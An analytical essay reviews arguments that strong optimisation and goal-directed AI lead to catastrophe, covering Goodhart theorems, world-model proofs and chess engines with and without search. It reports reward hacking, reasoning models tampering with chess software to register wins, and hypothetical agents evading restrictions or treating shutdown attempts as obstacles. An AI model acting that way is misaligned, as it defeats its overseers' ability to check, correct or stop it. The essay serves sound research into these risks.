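### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

A falling score for chatbot answers is a long way from human extinction. The hypothesis that Kovarik and colleagues call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, that virtually any goal specification would kill everyone if something pursued it to the extreme, covers that distance. They set out a representative argument for it in four steps:

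- *A1.* People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
- *A2.* An imperfect goal gives an agent instrumental reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
- *A3.* Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. They would also resist disruption that they could survive, which might give the agent a reason to kill them first.
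- *A4.* Restrictions on the agent's actions won't hold if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers so many ways round them.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a powerful robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without that order, rub out the chalk, or use some method nobody had thought of.

This is the *weak version* of the law, which concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. A *quantitative version* would specify how much optimisation it takes to cause harm and how that amount depends on the goal. A developer would need a quantitative version to judge whether a particular system is dangerous. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone can accept the weak version and still doubt that AI is a serious risk, because they don't expect anyone to reach the necessary level of optimisation.

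Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true, and the argument depends on their starting assumption of an arbitrarily powerful agent. A1 would apply equally to the designer of a best-of-n filter, who also has to specify what counts as a good answer. But A2 and A4 concern reasons to gather resources and get around restrictions, which matter only to a system that works out what would help it. A filter with a bad scoring rule will pick bad answers, but it won't try to gather resources.

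A filter could do more damage if it ranked complete plans by their predicted results and someone then carried out the best-ranked plan. That plan might involve seizing resources even though no component of the system had that goal. But the filter, the predictor and whoever carries out the plan would together be doing goal-directed reasoning, like the parts of Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

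Nobody can safely test the law by experiment, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need in order to test the argument. They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help to settle the dispute, but it is useless if its Moon stands still. Each step of the extinction argument imposes a similar requirement:

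| Step | What the model must include | An environment without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The things people care about are not basic ingredients of the model | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| A2 | The agent can alter or take apart almost anything | A copy of Earth inside a shooting game with mostly inert scenery |
| A3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space with no people |
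| A4 | There is at least one way round restrictions | A copy of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

For A4, the model's environment needs at least one of four features. It may contain other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to the agent's actions, let the agent copy itself, contain the machinery that enforces the restrictions, or work in ways the agent's designer doesn't know about. A model for any of the arguments must also be an attempt to represent reality at least roughly.

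A rigorous proof also requires that excellent experts could find nearly optimal strategies for the agent and prove them nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

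If they are right, the lack of a proof is weak evidence that AI is safe, but anyone who is confident of the law must rely on informal argument.

### Where the agent comes in

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It starts from the premises that developers can't express exactly what they want as a mathematical objective, and that training doesn't produce a model that perfectly satisfies the objective they do write down. The *discrepancy* is the difference between what the model scores well on and what developers want.

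The argument then draws on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who studied how a proxy and the true goal vary together under strong selection. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between the two, optimising the proxy stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases the expected true value falls without limit, which is worse than in the independent case, where it returns to average. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

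Maier and colleagues consider the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a model can go wrong in so many respects that the objective doesn't mention. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy. Nor can we infer how far wrong a model will go just from the number of ways it can go wrong.

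Even in the harmful regime, the theorems show only that developers will end up with a model they don't want. To get from there to a loss of human control, Maier and colleagues add the premise that agentic systems under strong optimisation will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist correction. They state openly that their conclusion depends on this premise. In support, they say that leading companies are trying to build agentic systems, and that deep learning's bias towards simple solutions may lead models to develop planning. They acknowledge that researchers only partly understand how agency emerges.

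In the mathematics, the optimiser is training, which selects among whole models, whereas in the account of losing control it is one of those models, which selects among its own actions. Training that selects hard for high scores might produce a model that plans to get them or one with many habits that happen to earn them, and the theorems hold in either case. Maier and colleagues themselves point out that training doesn't reliably produce a model that satisfies the training objective. If anything, this makes it harder to assume that the model will thoroughly optimise some other objective.

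The mathematics in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, does concern an agent's own actions. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The agent appears in the definitions. If $\rho^*(o\mid\pi)$ is the real probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$, and $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, then the agent's policy is

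$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{o}\rho^*(o\mid\pi)\,\hat r(o)$$

So the agent knows how the world works and takes whichever course of action maximises the proxy. This is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is about outcomes. Marklund and colleagues say their findings apply to any objective that present-day development produces, but they don't claim that such development produces agents that maximise those objectives.

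The paper's definition of catastrophe shows how much the maximiser matters. The paper compares two kinds of ignorance in a humanoid robot. If the robot's controller is a neural network with random settings, the robot falls over. If the controller is instead superintelligent and its *objective* is a network with random settings, the robot rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary preference, and people probably don't survive. Performance counts as catastrophic if it is far worse than the fallen robot's, towards that of the superintelligent one.

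When a proxy loses its correlation with the goal, the outcome falls back to the average of the available options. How bad this is depends on whether there is already an agent that pursues goals competently. Random behaviours would on average leave a robot lying on the floor, which is harmless, but competent pursuit of random goals would on average be a disaster. Under the argument's assumptions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would both avoid catastrophe and produce something valuable.

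*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the idea more concrete. Its baseline is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A course of events unrelated to human preferences is typically far worse than this baseline, because people have spent so long arranging the world to suit themselves. The paper defines an agent's performance as catastrophic when it undoes the benefits of that effort.

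### Selected habits and goals

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designer intended. Hadshar considered the evidence for it strong by 2023. She drew on a collection of more than 70 examples, mostly from toy environments, and knew of no catastrophic cases. She also cited experiments in which more capable systems departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes suddenly.

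Some of the harm came from systems that only made predictions. A healthcare screening program in use in 2019 estimated how sick patients were from the likely cost of their care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on treating them, and the program rated them as less sick than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. Cost was a bad proxy for sickness, and the result was unjust. The designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, but the program wasn't trying to keep costs down or to do anything else.

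A well-known example of reward hacking is a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. The program may have been pursuing points, but training would also have strengthened a set of reflexes that steered the boat round the same loop, because they would have earned just as many. Someone could test this by moving the targets after training and checking whether the program finds a new route, as it would if it predicted where points would come from, or keeps driving round the old loop out of habit.

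Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, are harder cases. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told such models to win against a chess engine. After inferring that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, models including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win.

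This is better evidence of a goal than the boat's circling, because the models changed their method when the ordinary one looked likely to fail, but still pursued the same result. That is behavioural goal-directedness, at least within this task. If the inference about the opponent's strength caused the change, it is also a simple example of goal-directed reasoning.

A habit reinforced by training could still explain part of the behavior. Models trained on tasks with automatic checks sometimes earn reward by passing the check in an unintended way. Training could therefore strengthen a general tendency to look for weaknesses in the software whenever a task is going badly, and a model might do this in a chess game without calculating that it would help there. The models' written reasoning is evidence, but it is inconclusive because a model may write a sensible justification for something it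 would have done anyway.

Changing what the exploit achieves would be a better test. Researchers could let a model learn, before it acts, that tampering will no longer register a win. A model that was choosing the exploit for its predicted result should then stop, so if it carries on at the same rate, habit is the better explanation. Researchers could also offer an exploit that would clearly work but looks quite unlike anything in training, since a planner could discover its use and a habit probably would not cover it.

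Even if the models passed both tests, it would still be unclear which goal they had. A model that wins a game normally could be trying to win as the user intended, to get the software to record a win, or to obey the literal instruction. These goals lead to different behavior only when cheating is possible. If the model cheats, the user's intended goal can't be the only thing guiding it, but either of the other two still could be.

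The tests also would not show how long the goal lasts. The instruction to win came from the researchers, and a model could pursue it resourcefully for one game without having any aim beyond that game. Cheating of this kind already causes practical trouble, for instance by inflating estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. For the argument about catastrophe, the important evidence would be a model that gave up a high score on its current task to gain something useful for a later one. A habit that training had selected only for scores on single tasks would not tend to produce that behavior.

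## Do long-term outcomes require goal-directed reasoning?

A system that cheats to win one game of chess might have no aims beyond that game. But if the necessity claim is true, a system that can bring about difficult long-term outcomes must reason towards them, and its goals must extend at least as far into the future as those outcomes. How plausible the claim is depends on what counts as a long-term outcome.

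### Three kinds of long-term outcome

- *A distant effect.* A pipe leaks slowly behind a bathroom wall, the joists rot, and twenty years later the floor falls in.
- *A fixed result in a familiar setting.* An automatic greenhouse produces tomatoes every summer for decades. It opens the vents when it gets hot and waters the soil when it gets dry, because its designers expected heat and drought.
- *A requested result despite surprises.* A good building contractor can put up a school, a warehouse or a bridge, whichever the client asks for, even if a supplier goes bankrupt and the ground turns out to be full of old mine workings.

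The leak involves no reasoning, and the greenhouse needs only a few rules. The essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes the extreme version of such a system as a glorified look-up table, which receives its whole policy during development and never changes it. Idealised agents, which model their environment and adapt, are at the other end of the essay's spectrum.

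A look-up table could not replace the contractor. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each with three possible results. Instructions written in advance would have to cover $3^{20}$ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion, and they would work for only one building. Whoever wrote them would also have to work out the right response to discoveries that nobody had made yet. A contractor who decides what to do after each stage has to respond only to the 20 results that occur.

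This rules out look-up tables, but not every system that lacks goal-directed reasoning. A rule such as "if a supplier fails, ring the next one on the list" covers a huge number of sequences, and Grace's tidying robot could do much of its work with rules like that. They fail when something happens that none of them covers. The claim that goal-directed reasoning is necessary is therefore plausible only for requested results, and more because of surprises than because of the length of the task.

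### Soares's argument

Nate Soares gives the best-known argument for such a link in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He wrote that AI was bad at long-horizon tasks and didn't seem to want much, and that these were "more-or-less the same fact". He uses "want" only to mean behaving in a goal-directed way. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of what was going on inside it.

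Soares argues that a large and partly unseen world will disrupt any plan, so only a system that keeps steering back toward its target will reliably reach it. In this sense, wanting something means continuing to steer back toward it. The ability to reach targets reliably and wanting both come in degrees, and Soares expects them to increase together.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay, explains its main point by imagining two people who notice that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves. One worries about AI risk and is relieved. The other wants an AI that can found and run companies, so they start working to change this. If they succeed, the first person no longer has that reason to be relieved.

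Soares gives no numbers, but arithmetic shows how much persistence matters. If a task has $k$ obstacles and the system returns to its target after each one with probability $q$, it returns every time with probability $q^k$. With 20 obstacles, a system that returns 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 82 per cent of attempts, while one that returns 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 12 per cent.

| Chance of returning after each obstacle | 5 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
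|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that one lapse ruins the task and that lapses are independent. Real projects often go better than this implies, because somebody notices the lapse and corrects it. They can also go worse, because a system that mishandles one obstacle may mishandle all similar ones.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

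The persistence can come from outside the system that does the work. Suppose a worker gets back on course after 90 per cent of obstacles, and a manager corrects nine in ten of the remaining lapses. The worker alone would finish a 20-obstacle task in 12 per cent of attempts. With the manager, the worker gets back on course after 99 per cent of obstacles and finishes the task in 82 per cent of attempts.

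Returning to a target doesn't have to involve reasoning either. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every nudge. Soares defines wanting without making any claim about an AI's internal states. He does say it is hard to imagine a skilled long-term planner that doesn't contain some fairly strong optimisation, but that assumes the system plans. The support for goal-directed reasoning comes from the variety of obstacles a system must overcome, since the process that returns the marble after a nudge would not get it past a lid on the bowl.

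The argument also applies whatever the target is. Soares further claims that a system can pursue a training target without wanting that target in particular, though he admits giving even less argument for this. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, but an alien watching them might have concluded that they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, because both aims led to the same behaviour until people invented birth control. Soares thinks an AI's target is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended. If it isn't, he argues, people who try to shut the system down become another obstacle for it to get around.

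### Christiano's objection

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares had overstated the link. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but disagreed that long tasks are the reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. If so, the tendency should grow with general competence, and every new language model is evidence about it, including those that can't yet do long tasks. People who expected AI to behave like an agent should therefore already have changed their minds to some extent.

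Christiano also objected to the definition of wanting. If you ask a language model how to achieve something, it will suggest a method, and if you tell it about an obstacle, it will suggest a way around it. By Soares's definition, the model plus whatever carries out its suggestions already wants the result. But you can ask the same model how to achieve something else, and it will help with that. The arguments for catastrophe require an AI whose aims people can't choose or test. Christiano thought the essay was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two senses of "wanting".

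One of Soares's defenders answered that an AI that wanted whatever its instructions told it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. On this reading, Soares claimed only that long-horizon ability goes with wanting, and whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. This defends the essay's title better than its ending, in which an AI treats its own developers as an obstacle. An AI would do that only if it had a target that they couldn't simply replace, and the ability to recover from setbacks doesn't imply that it has one.

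Christiano asked for a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. Another participant offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere: train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with ideas that people have had since. A model could pass this test of original thinking in a single answer, without having to recover from a setback, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two views.

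### When somebody else holds the goal

Suppose a doctor who wants to open a clinic describes the situation to a language model every morning, asks what to do next and follows its suggestion. The model remembers nothing from the day before, so when the clinic opens a few months later, only the doctor has remembered the goal from day to day. A *scaffold*, the software that feeds a language model instructions, memory and tools and calls it repeatedly, can fill the doctor's role by storing the objective as a line of text and sending it with every call.

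A common objection to proposals of this kind uses chess. No program can tell you at the start of a game which moves to play, because there are far too many possible games, so you have to consult it after every move. If you then play whatever it recommends, its reasoning determines how you play, and calling it an adviser is falsely reassuring. One response is that asking a question many times, as new things happen, doesn't seem very different from asking it once, and if one answer doesn't show that the program has the goal of making you win, it is unclear why forty answers would.

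Training could produce an AI that works towards a long-term outcome without wanting it. One participant imagined an AI that is supposed to work towards an objective six months away, but is trained by having a person look at an hour of its actions at a time and rate how promising they seem. Such an AI is more likely to end up wanting to take actions a rater would approve of than wanting the objective itself. It might also be worse at the job, since a rater will miss good moves that look odd. How much worse is unknown, but the alternative, training on results that take months to arrive, would be very expensive.

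The same participant compared this to an employee who cares only about the current assignment and gets a new one from a manager each week. Someone else objected that people throughout a company have goals, because employees want to please their bosses, who want to please theirs. That is true, but wanting to please your boss this week gives you much less reason to gather power than wanting the company to dominate its market in ten years.

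In all of these cases the combined system does goal-directed reasoning, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. The model may do some too. To answer the doctor's question well, it might represent an open clinic, predict the effects of various actions, choose between them and then stop. The necessity claim can therefore be true even if the conclusion people draw from it, that capable AI systems will pursue goals of their own, is false of the model. The danger of this arrangement depends on what holds the goal. A doctor can give up on the clinic or notice that a suggestion is illegal, but a scaffold that sends the same line of text ten thousand times will do neither unless somebody has built in a check.

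### Design without persistence

Some difficult work may involve no surprises until it is finished. Perhaps an AI could design a rocket in one go, the way a language model answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find out what they had left out of the specification, and ask for a new design. The AI would only ever be trying to meet a specification. Similarly, a novelist can decide how a book ends and then plant clues in the early chapters, which takes planning but little recovery from setbacks.

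The reply is that design also involves setbacks. An engineer tries an idea, finds that it fails, and tries another that might serve the same purpose, which has the same structure as carrying out a plan despite obstacles. But people may need to work this way only because they can't see the answer at once, and a large enough network might do in one step what takes them a month of tinkering. Even if the AI does have to tinker, its target is a design that meets the specification, and it has nothing further to pursue once it has produced one. In this arrangement, the human engineers must persist until the rocket reaches orbit.

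### Other wants

Byrnes accepts that people are trying to build AI that autonomously pursues long-term goals, and that such an AI may treat attempts to stop it as obstacles, but he denies that this shows we are doomed. An AI can want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people often do, and if its desire for integrity is strong enough, it will act with integrity whenever the two conflict. Developers might also design the AI's long-term desires so that they never make betraying the developers look attractive, though he is less sure how practical that is. Or they could keep people in the loop and not build autonomous systems at all.

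The obstacle arithmetic applies to outvoting as well. If integrity wins 99.9 per cent of conflicts and a project produces 1,000 of them, the chance that it wins every time is only 37 per cent. This calculation treats each conflict as an independent risk, so the figure is too low if integrity is a settled trait. An honest accountant, for example, doesn't face a separate risk of embezzling each day. The figure is too high if the AI is good at finding new options, because some of those will be unlike any situation in which its integrity has been tested.

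### Services and agents

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for separating capability from long-term goals in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a circuit design, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, without any one of them having goals about the world at large. If he is right, a society could get long-term results as it mostly does now, by having people combine the work of many specialists.

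The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools like these tend to turn into agents. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a system that acts by itself will outcompete one that only advises. He also argued that agents are better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how to use its computing time will learn faster than one that passively receives data.

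Branwen's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker where a company could lose its licence over a mistake, because the customer is then paying partly for an employee's signature. His point about learning is harder to limit to particular cases, but an agent that chooses its own experiments needs goals only about what to find out, and these can be as narrow as the question it is working on. Above all, he is describing incentives. If people turn services into agents because agents are cheaper and better, that is a reason to expect AI with long-term goals, but it doesn't show that long-term outcomes require such goals.

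### What competence at many goals implies

Under certain assumptions, competence requires one part of goal-directed reasoning, a predictive model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal as input and always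 responds to the same situation in the same way.

The agent needn't be perfect. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With a failure rate of 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least 90 per cent of the best chance anyone could have. Pick any action and any two states, and let $p$ be the true probability that the action leads from the first state to the second. An observer who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate $\hat p$ whose error is limited by

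$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

For an action that works half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 reveals the probability to within 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, the error is at most 0.0075. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals it to within 0.022 at that depth, so an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still know a lot. For an event that happens one time in a thousand, however, the error bound for the first agent at a depth of 101 is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could know very little about how likely the event is.

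In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it ten times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal. If the button works 70 per cent of the time, "at most 6" has a 35 per cent chance of coming true and "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than" for every $r$ up to 6 and switches at 7, from which we can infer that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely, so it may switch at a slightly different $r$. More presses make the estimate more precise.

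Depth matters because an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to know the probabilities. To have the best chance of opening the door now, it only needs to know which button is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities.

The paper also tested the method on agents that broke the method's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

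### Why the theorem doesn't produce goals

Richens and colleagues derive a model from an agent that already takes goals and achieves them, so their result doesn't prove the necessity claim. They compare their method with two familiar procedures. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, *inverse reinforcement learning* derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Whoever is asking supplies the goal, so the doctor's adviser would meet the definition if it were good enough, and so would a system that pursued nothing until somebody typed in a request.

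The theorem also shows only that the policy contains information, not that the agent uses this information to choose its actions, as goal-directed reasoning would require. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses its model for planning. A look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy every condition of the theorem, and an observer could extract accurate probabilities from it, although it never computed a prediction. No real machine could store such a table for a complicated environment. That is a good reason to expect capable agents to compute predictions, but it rests on physical limits on memory, not on the theorem. The peer-reviewed version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, though "contain" describes the result more exactly than "need".

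Still, this is more informative than the theorems behind coherence arguments. Those theorems let an observer assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, and the beliefs need have no connection to the real world. Richens and colleagues start from success, which people can measure, rather than from axioms of rationality, and they derive that the agent has knowledge of its actual environment. They suggest that people could improve safety by extracting a capable agent's model and using it to check the agent's plans. But a good enough model would in principle also let the agent work towards any well-defined objective, including ones that nobody requested.

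### Extensions and criticism

The theorem's environment includes chance events, but their probabilities never change and the agent can see everything. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the world model.

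His extension to agents that can't see everything implies, as he points out, that a near-optimal agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks identical. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After placing its bet, the agent can do no better than move at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually pass through the required states. An agent can therefore pass the test by doing one calculation and then moving at random. It needs to know the world, but it never has to steer back towards anything, and Soares's argument was entirely about steering back.

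Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of prediction tasks, not on every goal. He proves that an agent that can't see everything must have something like memory, which distinguishes past experiences that call for different predictions. He also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a policy that is optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment. That fits the greenhouse, which can produce tomatoes for decades while containing very little information about the world.

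An agent may also have to find out what kind of situation it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the junction with different memories in each. If a wrong turn loses 10 points, the agent always reaches the junction, and it scores within 1 point of the best possible in each building, then without discounting of later rewards its memories in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This result is closer to coping with surprises, but it concerns what the agent remembers about its surroundings, and the agent is again given its goal.

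The main criticism so far is that no realistic agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for a suboptimal agent that chooses using only its current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. A likely reason is that small shortfalls compound. If an agent is 1 per cent worse than the best at some step, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success falls to 37 per cent of the best possible. This matters because Richens and colleagues get high accuracy from poor agents only by assuming great depth. However, the proof covers only a narrow class of agents, which can't remember which sub-goals they have finished and so would struggle to complete a long sequence.

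Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. With a depth of 20 and a failure rate of 0.05 on the relevant goals, their bound on the error for an action that works half the time is 0.04, compared with 0.17 from the original theorem. The procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability. Their motivating example is an online shopping agent. Its success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in, picking the right version of a product and submitting the order. The agent can be completely wrong about the rest of the site and still buy the right item, so its success is evidence only that it predicts those critical steps accurately.

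## What game engines, organisms and organisations show

The theorems don't settle whether achieving difficult long-term outcomes requires goal-directed reasoning, so people who believe it does mostly point to successful examples, such as chess engines, humans and companies. How persuasive these examples should be depends on how many systems of other kinds failed at similar tasks, which a list of successes leaves out.

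### What a list of successes can prove

Suppose the necessity claim is false, and systems succeed equally often with and without goal-directed reasoning. The share of goal-directed systems among the successes will then match their share among the attempts. Call that share $s$. The chance that $n$ independent successes are all goal-directed is $s^n$, whereas if the necessity claim is true the chance is 1. A record of $n$ goal-directed successes therefore favours the claim by a ratio of

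$$\frac{1}{s^{n}}$$

If 95 per cent of attempts were goal-directed, ten such successes favour the claim by only about 1.7 to 1, so someone who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance would raise that to 63 per cent. If only half of the attempts were goal-directed, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1, and the same person would end up at 99.9 per cent.

Many of the usual examples are close to the first case. For example, nobody raises money for a particle collider without a plan for building it, so we can learn very little from existing colliders about how unplanned ones would have turned out.

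The calculation also overstates the support for the necessity claim, because it compares that claim with the view that goal-directed reasoning makes no difference. A more plausible alternative is that it helps a lot but isn't necessary. Suppose half of all attempts are goal-directed and these succeed ten times as often as the rest. Then ten elevenths of successes will be goal-directed, a sample of ten successes will be entirely goal-directed 39 per cent of the time, and the ratio will be about 2.6 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Even a balanced record can't easily distinguish "necessary" from "very useful". The difference may not matter to a company deciding what to build, but it matters to anyone who claims that capable AI *must* pursue goals.

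Successes are also easy to overcount. Ten chess engines that share a search method are closer to one observation than to ten. And if we call a system goal-directed *because* it succeeded, every successful system will count as goal-directed, whatever happened inside it.

### Chess with and without search

Chess is one of the few fields in which researchers have built players with and without a planning component and made them compete. The engines AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves, combine neural networks with a search. A *policy network* rates each legal move, and a *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. The search tries sequences of moves and replies, concentrating on those the networks rate highly. With the search switched off, the engine can still play by choosing either the move with the highest policy rating or the move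 that leads to the position with the best value.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between these versions in which each pair played 400 games. They also gave each player 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player found the whole winning sequence. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent of the available game points.

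| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
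| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search clearly helps. Leela with search should take about 93 per cent of the points against its own value network playing without search. But that network alone came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for most of what search adds to a weaker one. The best engines still use both a network and search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026, on a computer-chess scale that isn't comparable with the one in the table.

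To train the transformer, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because a new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions used to test it had appeared there.

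I don't think this is a clear counterexample to the necessity claim, because of how it chooses moves, how it finishes games and how it learned.

The network has no search, but it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the best. That is already a shallow kind of goal-directed reasoning. A network that directly outputs a move would be a better test. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small one, and it solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for a network of the same size that predicted values. Much of this gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 move values. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that the training loss also matters, since changing it was enough to bring a searchless transformer level with the searching version of AlphaZero on puzzles.

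The transformer also had trouble finishing games. When it was winning overwhelmingly, several moves would all score close to 100 per cent, and it had no record of which one it had been following up. It might start one winning plan, switch to another, and keep switching until it drew or even lost. For its online games, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The steadiness therefore came from Stockfish, which searches. Human opponents may also have hidden the problem, because they tend to resign lost positions. Bots don't, which is one possible reason why the transformer's rating against them was only 2299.

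*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* would lead us to expect this kind of failure. The transformer was excellent at judging the next move but poor at sticking to a plan. Fixing this needn't require much of a planner, though. It might have been enough to keep a short note of the plan it was following, or to score faster wins slightly higher.

Finally, the transformer learned from 15.3 billion examples that Stockfish produced by looking ahead, and Leela's policy network likewise learned to match the results of a search. The planning took place before the game, and training stored some of its results in a network that could use them quickly. The transformer is therefore good evidence that a system can use the products of goal-directed reasoning without repeating all the work, but poor evidence that the work was unnecessary. Because it relies on those stored results,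 it would need retraining on new searches if the rules of chess changed, although it handles new positions well.

### Planning inside networks

A network that plays without an external search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold information about h4 before any of these moves is played.

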